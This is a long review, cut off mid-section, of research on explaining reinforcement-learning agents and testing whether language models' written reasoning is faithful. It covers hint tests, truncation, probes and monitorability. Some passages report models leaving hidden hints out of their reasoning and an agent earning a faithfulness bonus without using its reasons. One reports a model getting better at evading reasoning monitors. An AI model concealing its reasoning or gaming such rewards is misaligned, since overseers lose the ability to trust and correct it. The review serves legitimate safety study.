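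The main test was a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Under one strategy, Rescue, they do this as soon as they can. Under another, Search, they explore all the rooms first. Sometimes both strategies lead to the same next move, but the decision path behind the move can still reveal which strategy is in use. Under Search, the path consists mostly of checks for unexplored rooms, while under Rescue it also includes checks for rubble.

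The researchers checked GPT-4's explanations by hand for 20 situations of each type. In ambiguous situations where the agent was following Search, GPT-4 identified the right strategy 90% of the time when it had the path. It never did so when it instead had a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour. Without the path, it defaulted to Rescue, presumably because that is what a sensible person would do. This default made GPT-4 look fairly accurate when the agent was following Rescue, at 60% with the recorded sample and 70% with no information about behaviour.

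In the ambiguous Search situations, explanations based on the path were right about the agent's specific goal only 35% of the time. A path also covers only the current decision. When the agent was about to complete a goal under Rescue, GPT-4 correctly predicted the agent's next action only 40% of the time from the path-based explanation, compared with 75% from an explanation based on recordings.

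Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Explanations based on the path contained far fewer than the others. Explanations based on recordings sometimes contained more than those written without any data, apparently because GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had no data. The hallucination rate did not predict how well GPT-4 could anticipate the agent's next action.

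In a study with 29 university students, each participant watched part of a run, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Path-based explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 80%. The odds were about 14 times as high as with explanations based on recordings and 18 times as high as with the raw text of the path. These ratios suggest that the two weaker kinds of explanation may have been worse than none, although the study does not report that comparison. Path-based explanations did not differ significantly from a human expert's.

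The students showed no significant preference between path-based explanations and those based on recordings, even though they made much worse predictions with the recording-based ones. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been right for another agent. They also preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones, although there was no significant difference in how well they predicted with each. The statements they marked as false were not significantly related to the ones that were false.

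The improvement over no explanation is good evidence of simulatability. But the researchers measured accuracy on agents with hand-written strategies. This gave them a correct answer to compare with, but it also made the agents easier to copy, since written rules fit naturally into a tree. A tree that copies a neural network could pick the wrong feature. If the north aisle is always the wet one, a tree that checks for "north" and a tree that checks for "wet" will copy the robot equally well, and the language model will accurately describe whichever one it gets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee faithfulness, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

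### Summaries of a whole policy

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes SySLLM, a system that summarises an agent's general behaviour. A program first translates everything the agent observes and does into sentences such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left". GPT-4 Turbo then reads the text of 50 runs, along with a description of the task, and writes a summary. Because the model's output varies, SySLLM generates several summaries and ranks them by how close each is in meaning to their average. It keeps one from the middle of the ranking, because the closest tend to be vague and the furthest too specific.

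In one game, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. SySLLM described an agent with a narrow field of view as following the right-hand wall, a habit that the task description would not have suggested. It described the behaviour of an agent that moved at random as having no structure. So the language model was not simply restating the task.

To check the summaries, graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, SySLLM covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of SySLLM's. All the students rejected its claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls". These figures are evidence that the summaries match what the agents visibly do. They are weaker evidence for claims such as that an agent avoids lava because it is aware of danger, since a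 person watching a video cannot see awareness either.

Admoni and colleagues then compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects video clips of important and varied moments. They recruited 200 people, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. Participants watched a longer video of an agent and rated both kinds of summary. The text summary was the favourite of 75.5% of them, with an average preference rating of 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference.

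In a separate task, each participant received either text or highlights and had to choose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than guessing, and they did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier report of the work, gives odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, which do not consistently favour either method. These results do not show that text was better, and the study was not designed to prove that the two methods are equally good, so the researchers' description of the text group as performing "equally well or better" is too generous.

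On the question about the agent with the narrow view, people who had read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. One participant liked the text because the agent sometimes turned unexpected corners and "the summary explains why". But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text using only descriptions of observations, actions and rewards, so it had no more access than the participant to whatever made the agent turn.

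The agents' different success rates also made the identification task easier. The three opened the door 93%, 77% and 0% of the time, so one sentence about competence could have been enough to tell them apart. A harder version would use agents that succeed equally often for different reasons, such as one robot that avoids water and another that avoids the north aisle.

### Turning an explanation back into a policy

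If an explanation describes a policy well, an agent should be able to act on it. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by converting them into rules and using those rules to control the agent.

In one system, a user asks a question such as "When will you uptilt?" about an agent that adjusts mobile-phone antennas. A language model only translates the question into a database query. An ordinary program then converts measurements into levels such as "low" and "medium", groups similar states in which the agent took that action, finds what the common states in each group share, and inserts the result into a template. One condition for tilting an antenna up was interference below medium, low throughput, and low to medium values for three other features. The researchers also tried having language models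 write the text, but the models left out some of the information.

To turn the text back into rules, the program gives each condition a weight, which is the share of matching states in which the agent took the action. If the left aisle was wet in 100 recorded states and the robot turned right in 80 of them, that condition has a weight of 0.8 for turning right. For a new state, the program adds up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one.

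| Task | How often the rules chose the agent's action | What happened when the rules were in control |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 73% | About 17% of the highest score recorded |
| Landing a spacecraft | 41% | Negative scores |
| Driving a car up a hill | 75%, or 94% after refinement | Reached the top in some runs |
| Tilting antennas | 70% to 80% | Average reward of 0.50 to 0.54, compared with the agent's 0.55 |

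The figures for the first three tasks, apart from the refined rules, are averages over several settings. The researchers also measured agreement on the same recordings that produced the rules, so agreement in new situations might be lower.

In the pole task, the rules did badly despite 73% agreement with the agent, because a few mistakes at critical moments are enough to drop the pole. Good performance can be misleading too, since rules can do better at a task while describing the agent less accurately. In the antenna task, rules with only two levels per feature earned 0.544 and matched the agent 70% of the time, while more detailed rules earned 0.505 and matched it 80% of the time.

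Terra and colleagues argue that an explanation is more trustworthy if following it completes the task. Completing the task matters to an engineer who wants to replace the agent with the rules, but it shows only that the text describes some workable method. Someone trying to understand the agent needs to know how often the rules agree with it. Even that rate comes from a program applying the rules, which can weigh many conditions at once. The antenna explanations had about 17 to 21 conditions in total, and a person who read them might do much worse.

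### When the answer is in the prompt

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as explainers of an agent's actions. Each model received a state from the pole or spacecraft task, the agent's action, the physical rules, and a list of how much each feature had contributed to the action. The list came from integrated gradients, a method that estimates each input's contribution to a network's output.

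Experts scored the explanations from 0 to 2 on two measures. Soundness meant getting the physics right and showing how the action served the agent's goal. Fidelity meant naming the features that contributed most according to the list. The researchers compared ordinary prompting with a search in which the model repeatedly criticised and revised its explanation, and with fine-tuning on 500 examples. These are the average soundness scores for the spacecraft:

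| Model | Prompting | Search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |

The fidelity scores were similar. The test used only 15 states per task, and all these models are now old. Since o1-preview already had a perfect score, current models would probably make few mistakes in such simple physics.

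Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation is faithful. The fidelity measure checks whether the model repeated items from a list in its prompt, and nobody tested whether the list was right. The soundness measure gives an explanation 0 if it contradicts the agent's goal, and one of the researchers' examples is "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad". If an agent had learned to do this, the true explanation would score 0. The prompt also told the models to explain how the action helped the lander reach the pad, so, like the Frogger network, they had to give a sensible reason whether or not the agent had one.

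The researchers also tried replacing the experts with three language-model judges that voted on each score. The judges matched the experts on 76% of soundness scores and 72% of fidelity scores. But the experts had given full marks to 75% of the explanations for soundness and 71% for fidelity, so a judge that always gave full marks would have matched them almost as often. The judges identified only 1 of the 12 explanations that the experts considered partly sound. They tended to give full marks to fluent text that contained some correct points, so their scores partly measured plausibility.

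The list of contributions also needs to be tested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) warned about a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence an agent. If a map highlights a puddle, a person might conclude that the robot is avoiding water. Atrey and colleagues tested interpretations like this in Atari games by changing the game's state, and the results often did not fit the interpretation. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but should not count as explanations until someone has tested them.

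### Finding the smallest change that matters

In a small enough environment, a program can run such tests exhaustively. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, present a method that finds the smallest change to a state that would make the agent act differently. It describes each state as a list of features and measures the distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − xⱼ′| + (number of categories that differ)

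where the sum covers numerical features such as position. Moving the robot one tile is a change of 1, and so is changing a tile from wet to dry.

Starting from the actual state, the program looks up the policy's action in every state one step away. If the action is the same, it continues to that state's neighbours, and otherwise it stops there. This produces a connected region of states in which the agent takes the same action, and the nearest states in which it takes a different one. The program doesn't copy the policy, so it avoids the errors a decision tree makes when copying it.

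In the earlier case of the wet aisle with a pallet in it, drying the floor alone or removing the pallet alone leaves the action unchanged. At a distance of 2, with the floor dry and the pallet gone, the robot turns left, so the search shows that "because the floor was wet" is an incomplete explanation.

Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's location and the trained policy picked the passenger up. The policy chose the same action in only two other states in the region, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. An explanation that the taxi picked up the passenger because they were in the same place would pass this test.

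In another state, the taxi drove south towards the passenger. That state belonged to a region of 125 states in which the taxi always drove south, even though the passenger and destination were in many different places. The passenger's position was therefore often irrelevant to the move. A language model would probably explain that the taxi was going to fetch the passenger, which would be incomplete at best. Elashkin and Grumberg did not use their method to check written explanations, but an engineer could do so by changing whatever the text gives as the reason and looking up the action the policy then takes.

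The method requires a deterministic policy and discrete features. The full search quickly becomes impractical as features are added, since 20 yes-or-no features give 2^20 states, or just over a million. A shorter version stops at the nearest change, so if that change involves two features, it checks at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 states. Somebody also has to choose the features, and if "wet" and "shiny" are a single feature, no search can separate them. Some of the states may be impossible in practice, so the agent's behaviour in them may not matter.

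### Which tests would catch a false explanation

Suppose a robot has learned to avoid the north aisle whether or not it is wet. The aisle has been wet in every recording, and another model explains that the robot goes south to keep off the wet floor. The tests in this literature would produce very different results for this false explanation.

| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| People say whether they like the explanation | It passes, because the reason is sensible |
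| Experts compare it with videos | It passes, because the robot always stays dry |
| People match it to one of three videos | It passes, unless another robot also stays dry |
| People use it to predict the robot's route in the same building | It passes |
| A program turns it into a rule and delivers boxes in the same building | It passes, with perfect agreement |
| Someone dries the north aisle and wets the south one | It fails, because the robot still goes south |

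The first test measures plausibility. The next four measure how well the explanation fits the robot's behaviour, but they cannot distinguish the two reasons when the north aisle is always the wet one. Only the last test, the kind STACHE automates, changes the factor cited in the explanation and checks whether the action changes too. It also requires access to the policy, so an outsider with only recordings of the robot cannot run it.

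## Reasons an agent writes before it acts

An agent writes its chain of thought first and then acts with that text in its input, so the text can influence the action, unlike an explanation that another model writes afterward. Premise 5, that the explanation states what produced the action, is therefore more likely to be true of a chain of thought than of an outside model's explanation.

Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning explains its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed present chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in autonomous systems (17 of 27 papers) and medicine (16 of 42). However, *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning text that is part of the computation from text that rationalises an answer the model reached in some other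 way. A reader can't tell the two apart from the text alone, so researchers change the question, change the reasoning, or examine the network before the reasoning starts.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the tester adds something to a question that should not affect the answer. If it does affect the answer, the tester checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this test. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models tended to choose A on new questions where it was wrong, and they wrote convincing reasons that did not mention the pattern.

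*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test. The tester picks open-ended questions that the model normally answers correctly and plants a hint that points to a wrong answer. The score is

admission rate = (switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If 80 of 200 answers switch, and the reasoning for 20 of those 80 cites the hint's influence, the rate is 25%. The other 120 answers don't count because there was no influence to cite. With wrong hints and open-ended questions, the model is unlikely to have given the hinted answer without the hint.

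Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-R1. Among the cases where a model used a hint, the share in which it mentioned doing so was often below 20%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised this share at first, but it levelled off while still low. The researchers also trained models in environments that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. Following the hint became the most important rule in the learned policy, but the models hardly ever mentioned it in their reasoning. The reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in the training favoured mentioning the rule.

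Newer measurements look more favourable at first. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model, and analysed the model's thinking separately from its answer to the user.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
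| Neither | 11.8% |

The thinking mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 20% because it comes from a keyword search, which also counts mentions that don't admit the hint mattered. For example, a model might write "the user suggests B, but I should check" and then argue for B on other grounds. The answers didn't mention the hint in 67% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also counted keywords, found that only two models mentioned hints fairly consistently in both their thinking and their answers. One was DeepSeek-R1, at 95.5% in its thinking and 72.5% in its answers.

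Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any account in sentences leaves most of it out. Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. One replaced the reasoning with three dots and counted the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. In some models, over half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed another test. Models also mentioned hints much more often when given a larger reasoning budget.

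A hint that reversed the answer is a large omission, because someone who relied on the reasoning would wrongly expect the same answer after the tester removed the hint. The objection is right that the omission does not make the rest of the reasoning false, just as a robot that mentions the water but not the pallet has told part of the truth.

Chance also complicates the test because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a single run therefore proves little. If a model gives the hinted answer 5% of the time without the hint and 25% of the time with it, about a fifth of the hinted answers would probably have occurred anyway, and reasoning that leaves out the hint in those cases is accurate.

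The test also stops working when models stop following hints, because the denominator then shrinks towards zero. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that this is happening as models improve. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning is faithful. A model that ignores planted hints may still have other unstated reasons, which this test can't detect.

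### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A tester can also alter the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

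The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option. It then chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly nearer. On this question, at least, the model's answer depended on its written reasoning.

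Two further tests checked for computation that the text does not show. Filling the space with dots instead of reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning does not come merely from having more time to compute. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues found little sign that reasoning influences a model's answers most where it improves accuracy most. On a set of logic questions called LogiQA, reasoning improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. Yet when they cut the reasoning short, the model's answer differed from the one it gave after its full reasoning 26% of the time, averaged over all the cutting points. Only AQuA had a higher rate, at 44%. Reasoning can therefore determine an answer without improving it. Larger models also depended less on their reasoning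 on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it.

If corrupting the text changes the answer, the text has some influence. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake. Most users would prefer a model that corrects mistakes, but such a model would look unfaithful in this test.

### Looking for the decision before the reasoning starts

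In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to test whether models already have an answer before they write anything. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations align with that direction.

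The researchers measured the probe with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. If two "yes" cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three "no" cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a "yes" and a "no" case. The 0.9 is higher than all three "no" scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

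On the easier tasks, the model's final answer was largely predictable before it wrote any reasoning. For every model, the AUROC of these predictions was above 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on judging whether social behaviour is acceptable. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on judging whether statements about sport are plausible, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning tended to help most.

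The probe might only be detecting features of the question that make one answer likely. Cox and colleagues tested this by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations as it wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer. This changed more answers than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used the claim to support its new answer. In others, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

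The push continued until the final answer, so it may have affected the answer directly rather than through an earlier commitment. It also had little effect on the only tested model that was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, although probes could partly predict that model's answers. The evidence for early commitment is therefore weakest for models trained this way, which are the most relevant here.

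Even when a model has an answer early, the reasoning text can still change it. On the anachronism questions, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed over half of them in every model.

### An agent that decides whether to speak

All of these experiments used questions that required an answer. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an agent that can also stay silent. The agent follows a conversation among several people and decides at each point whether to speak. For instance, it should speak up if the group has agreed on the wrong deadline. The data came from about 16,000 artificial conversations, and speaking was the right choice at roughly 13% of the decision points.

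The agent was Qwen3-8B, a language model that can either decide directly or reason first, using the same weights. Mendi and Bent also trained a version on the decisions alone. The score in the table is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts the two actions equally, even though silence is usually the correct action.

| Policy | Score | Spoke when it should have been silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
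|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on decisions, direct | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained on decisions, reasoning first | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Without reasoning, the original model spoke almost every time. Asking it to reason changed its policy, and it spoke much less often. The best policy in the table acts without writing reasons, and making it write them makes it worse. If an engineer deployed the direct version and asked the reasoning version to explain the direct version's decisions, the explanations would describe a different policy.

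Mendi and Bent then used probes to find out when the decision forms. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a probe that always predicts silence would be right about 87% of the time. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, since it gives every case the same score. They also trained a simple classifier on the text of the conversation alone to see how much it could predict. They compared conversations of the same type so that a probe could not succeed by telling the types apart.

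Before the reasoning policy wrote its reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the classifier that saw only the words, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. For the direct policy, which was trained on decisions, a probe reached 0.997 before the model had written anything. So the direct policy had its decision as soon as it had read the conversation, but the reasoning policy apparently did not.

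Probes at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning reached an AUROC of no more than about 0.68, and the decision became readable only near the end. The agent may weigh the situation and then make up its mind. But by the end it may also have written something like "I should stay silent", and the probe could be picking up the effect of that sentence. The late rise in AUROC therefore doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the decision.

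The result from before reasoning also depends on the material, since it came from conversations shortened to three lines. In full conversations, the activations before reasoning contained some information about the decision beyond what could be inferred from the text, though much less than they contained after it.

To test whether the reasoning influenced the decision, Mendi and Bent cut it off halfway, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. When they replaced all of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% of the decisions changed. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, which is what this model does when it doesn't reason. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the agent back towards its habit of speaking. The result of cutting the reasoning short is not enough alone to show that the decisions depended on what the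 missing half said.

Mendi and Bent took the difference as their estimate of how much the content mattered:

40.3 − 27.7 = 12.6 percentage points

Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved modestly more decisions than filler did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Format may explain part of it, because half a page of real reasoning resembles the usual text more than filler does. Half of the reasoning from another conversation would have been a stricter control.

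### Better reasons that are not more faithful

Each artificial conversation contained one of five kinds of gap, such as a factual mistake, an undefined term or missing data, so the correct reason for speaking was known. Mendi and Bent used GPT-5 to sort the agent's written reasons into the same five kinds, then checked whether each reason was the correct one.

The original model gave the correct reason 37.8% of the time. This rose to 42.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, and to 47.4% when the reward also included a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning. An engineer might take this as a sign that training had made the agent's explanations more faithful.

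However, the comparison is with the reason the agent should have had, so an agent that truthfully gives a bad reason gets a lower mark, as with the soundness scores for the spacecraft explanations. The labels are also unreliable. Two people who sorted 120 of the written reasons chose the same category only 38.3% of the time.

Mendi and Bent used a probe to look for the stated reason in the network's activations, in cases where the stated and correct reasons differed. At the end of the original model's reasoning, the category the probe read matched the stated reason in 40.4% of these cases and the correct reason in 20.2%. Before the reasoning, the figures were 25.8% and 34.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The stated reason seems to have formed during the writing, though by the end the probe may only be recovering words the model has just produced.

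If reasoning affects what an agent does, some of its reasons should form only as it writes, so a reason that appears during the writing isn't necessarily a rationalisation.

### Why a reward for depending on the reasoning failed

The bonus was an attempt to train faithfulness directly. Its formula was

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The first factor is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise. The variable dep is 1 if the agent decides differently when its reasoning is shortened, and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a correct decision that does not depend on the complete reasoning, and 1.3 for a correct decision that does.

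Mendi and Bent trained three agents with the bonus and three without it. They then measured how much the content of the reasoning mattered, using the same comparison with filler that had shown a difference of 12.6 points for the original model.

| Reward | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

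No run exceeded the original model. The average was 8.4 points with the bonus and 2.9 without it, but runs with the same reward differed by as much as 18 points, so three runs with each reward are too few to establish that the bonus helped. With only one run of each, the bonus could have appeared, by chance, to help a lot or to do slight harm.

Mendi and Bent think the bonus failed because it relied on cutting the reasoning short without comparing the result to filler. Suppose the agent reasons and then correctly stays silent. With shortened reasoning, it falls back on its habit and speaks, so dep is 1 and it earns 1.3, whatever the missing text said. When speaking is right, the agent usually speaks with the shortened reasoning too, and it earns only 1. Most of the bonus therefore goes to correct silences, and the agent can collect it by needing a complete stretch of reasoning without using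 any of the reasons in it.

The robot arm that learned from counterfactual feedback had no such shortcut, because its training changed the meaning of the text and the correct movement together. A bonus based on the same principle would reward the agent only if replacing one reason with another changed its decision in the direction the new reason supported.

Lack of signal was a problem as well. The agents trained with GRPO, and in the original set-up about 15 of every 16 groups gave no training signal because every attempt in the group earned the same reward. According to the formula for such groups, an agent that makes the same choice about 99% of the time at each decision point would produce about that share. More varied sampling and groups of 16 attempts reduced the share to about 3 in 16, but the agent's decisions still didn't improve. So the reward would probably have needed fixing even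 with plenty of signal.

### When the reasoning has to carry information

The case for trusting a model's written reasoning is stronger on hard tasks. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this argument. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad rather than a narrative about the model's thinking. METR's experiments suggest that the scratchpad might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice.

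A planted hint such as "the answer is B" is a poor test of this argument because following it takes no working, unlike a hint that requires calculation. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, both now old, mentioned hints far more often when the hint was an equation than when it was a bare answer. The results on AQuA and logical deduction are consistent with this, since the models did much worse on both tasks without their reasoning.

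An agent's written reasoning should therefore reveal more about its plans than about its habits. A robot probably has to write down a route around six blocked aisles. If it has learned to avoid the north aisle, though, it can turn south without any working, so the habit may never appear in the text. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what policy the agent has learned, because reinforcement learning often leaves unwanted habits behind.

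Habits can also affect a plan without appearing in it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can sway a series of small, plausible-looking choices in the reasoning. If the robot lists the pros and cons of each aisle, its bias against the north one might show up only as a slightly longer list of cons. The essay argues that such nudges may lead to some harmful behaviour but would not be enough for complex scheming, which needs explicit reasoning.

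*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the broadest evidence that a model's reasons help people predict it, although other language models stood in for the people. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. A predictor saw the model's answer for the first patient and guessed its answer for the second, once with the model's explanation and once without. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

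(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they achieve 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 / 0.30). The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of an explanation written for users. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the models had some information about their own decisions that an outside explainer lacked.

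Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited an easily understood principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, which was the opposite of what that principle predicted.

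These were yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, so they provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied harder problems in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. The researchers had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the final output. Several leading models scored highly on both. But reasoning can be clear and sufficient and still leave out the deciding factor, and the researchers say that their method does not replace tests in which a model tries to evade its monitors.

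OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that a later version was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

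## Whether agents can be trained to report what drives them

An agent's written reasons can leave out whatever decided its action. *Why2Speak* added a bonus for depending on those reasons, but this did not fix the problem. Other researchers have tried training for explanations that let a reader infer the decision, that give reasons fitting the situation and the action, or that match a cause the researchers have established in some other way.

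Suppose the robot that always avoids the north aisle says it went south because that aisle was wet. If the aisle really is wet, training for inferability or consistency would reward this false explanation. Only training on a cause established by experiment would penalise it.

### Explanations that let a reader infer the decision

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to explain the decisions of other agents, such as players of the strategy game StarCraft II and language models answering exam questions. The explainer sees the situation but not the decision, so it can't simply restate what the agent did. Other language models read the situation and the explanation, then estimate how likely each possible decision is. The higher the probability they give the agent's actual decision, the more reward the explainer earns.

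This reward estimates how easily people could infer the decision from an explanation, not how much they would like the explanation. Collecting enough human judgements would be expensive, so three language models stand in for people. Since people would disagree about the same explanation, the researchers also train a network called a rectified flow to generate a range of possible judgements.

For a question with four options, a judgement is a list of four probabilities. The researchers take a list of random numbers, z₀, and a proxy's list, z₁, and mix them:

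z_t = t · z₁ + (1 − t) · z₀

Here t is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives t, the mixture, the situation and the explanation, and learns to output z₁ − z₀, the direction from the random list to the proxy's list. After training, it can start from new random numbers and follow the directions it outputs to reach a new judgement. The reward is the average score that these judgements give to the agent's actual decision. The researchers train the explainer on this reward with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

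They also reward individual sentences. If the probability of the actual decision rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after one sentence and to 0.8 after the next, the two sentences receive rewards of 0.2 and 0.3.

Yang and colleagues prove that the flow can remove some of the proxies' errors. Their main result assumes that a proxy's judgement is a human judgement plus random noise of size σ_r. With n possible decisions, the noise puts the proxies' judgements at a distance of √n · σ_r from people's. If the flow starts from noise of size σ, the distance is at most

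ε + L√n · |σ − σ_r|

where ε is the error in fitting the proxies and L is a constant that is often close to 1. With four options and σ_r = 0.5, the proxies are at a distance of 1. If the researchers guess σ = 0.6 and L is 1, the limit is 0.2 plus the fitting error. But if all three proxies are too easily persuaded by fluent text, their errors are not random noise around human judgement, and this result does not apply.

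To test the explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o infer the agent's decision from them. For StarCraft, it was correct 76.4% of the time, compared with 64.0% when the explainer had trained directly on the proxies' scores. Forty-five people also read explanations of answers to maths problems, and inferred the answer 89.2% of the time with the new method and 63.5% with the better of two alternatives. The reported comparison had no condition without an explanation, so it doesn't rule out that some participants solved the problems themselves.

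The explainer can do the same, because in both of the published exam examples the decision to be explained is the correct answer. An explainer that gets better at medicine or law will earn more reward on such questions even if it learns nothing about the agent. OpenAI's o3-mini, with no training on the agents' decisions, reached 73.9% on the maths problems, not far below the trained explainer's 80.4%. It reached only 45.5% on StarCraft, where there is no textbook answer. The large gain from training on StarCraft suggests that the explainer learned something about how those agents play.

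An explainer rewarded for predicting an agent's decisions could still learn the wrong reason for them, since any account that predicts the same decisions earns the same reward. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses outcome-based rewards to train language models to explain people's risky choices. However well the explanations fit those choices, the model has not observed the thinking behind them. The same limit applies to an explainer that sees only an agent's situations and decisions.

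### Reasons that agree with the scene and the action

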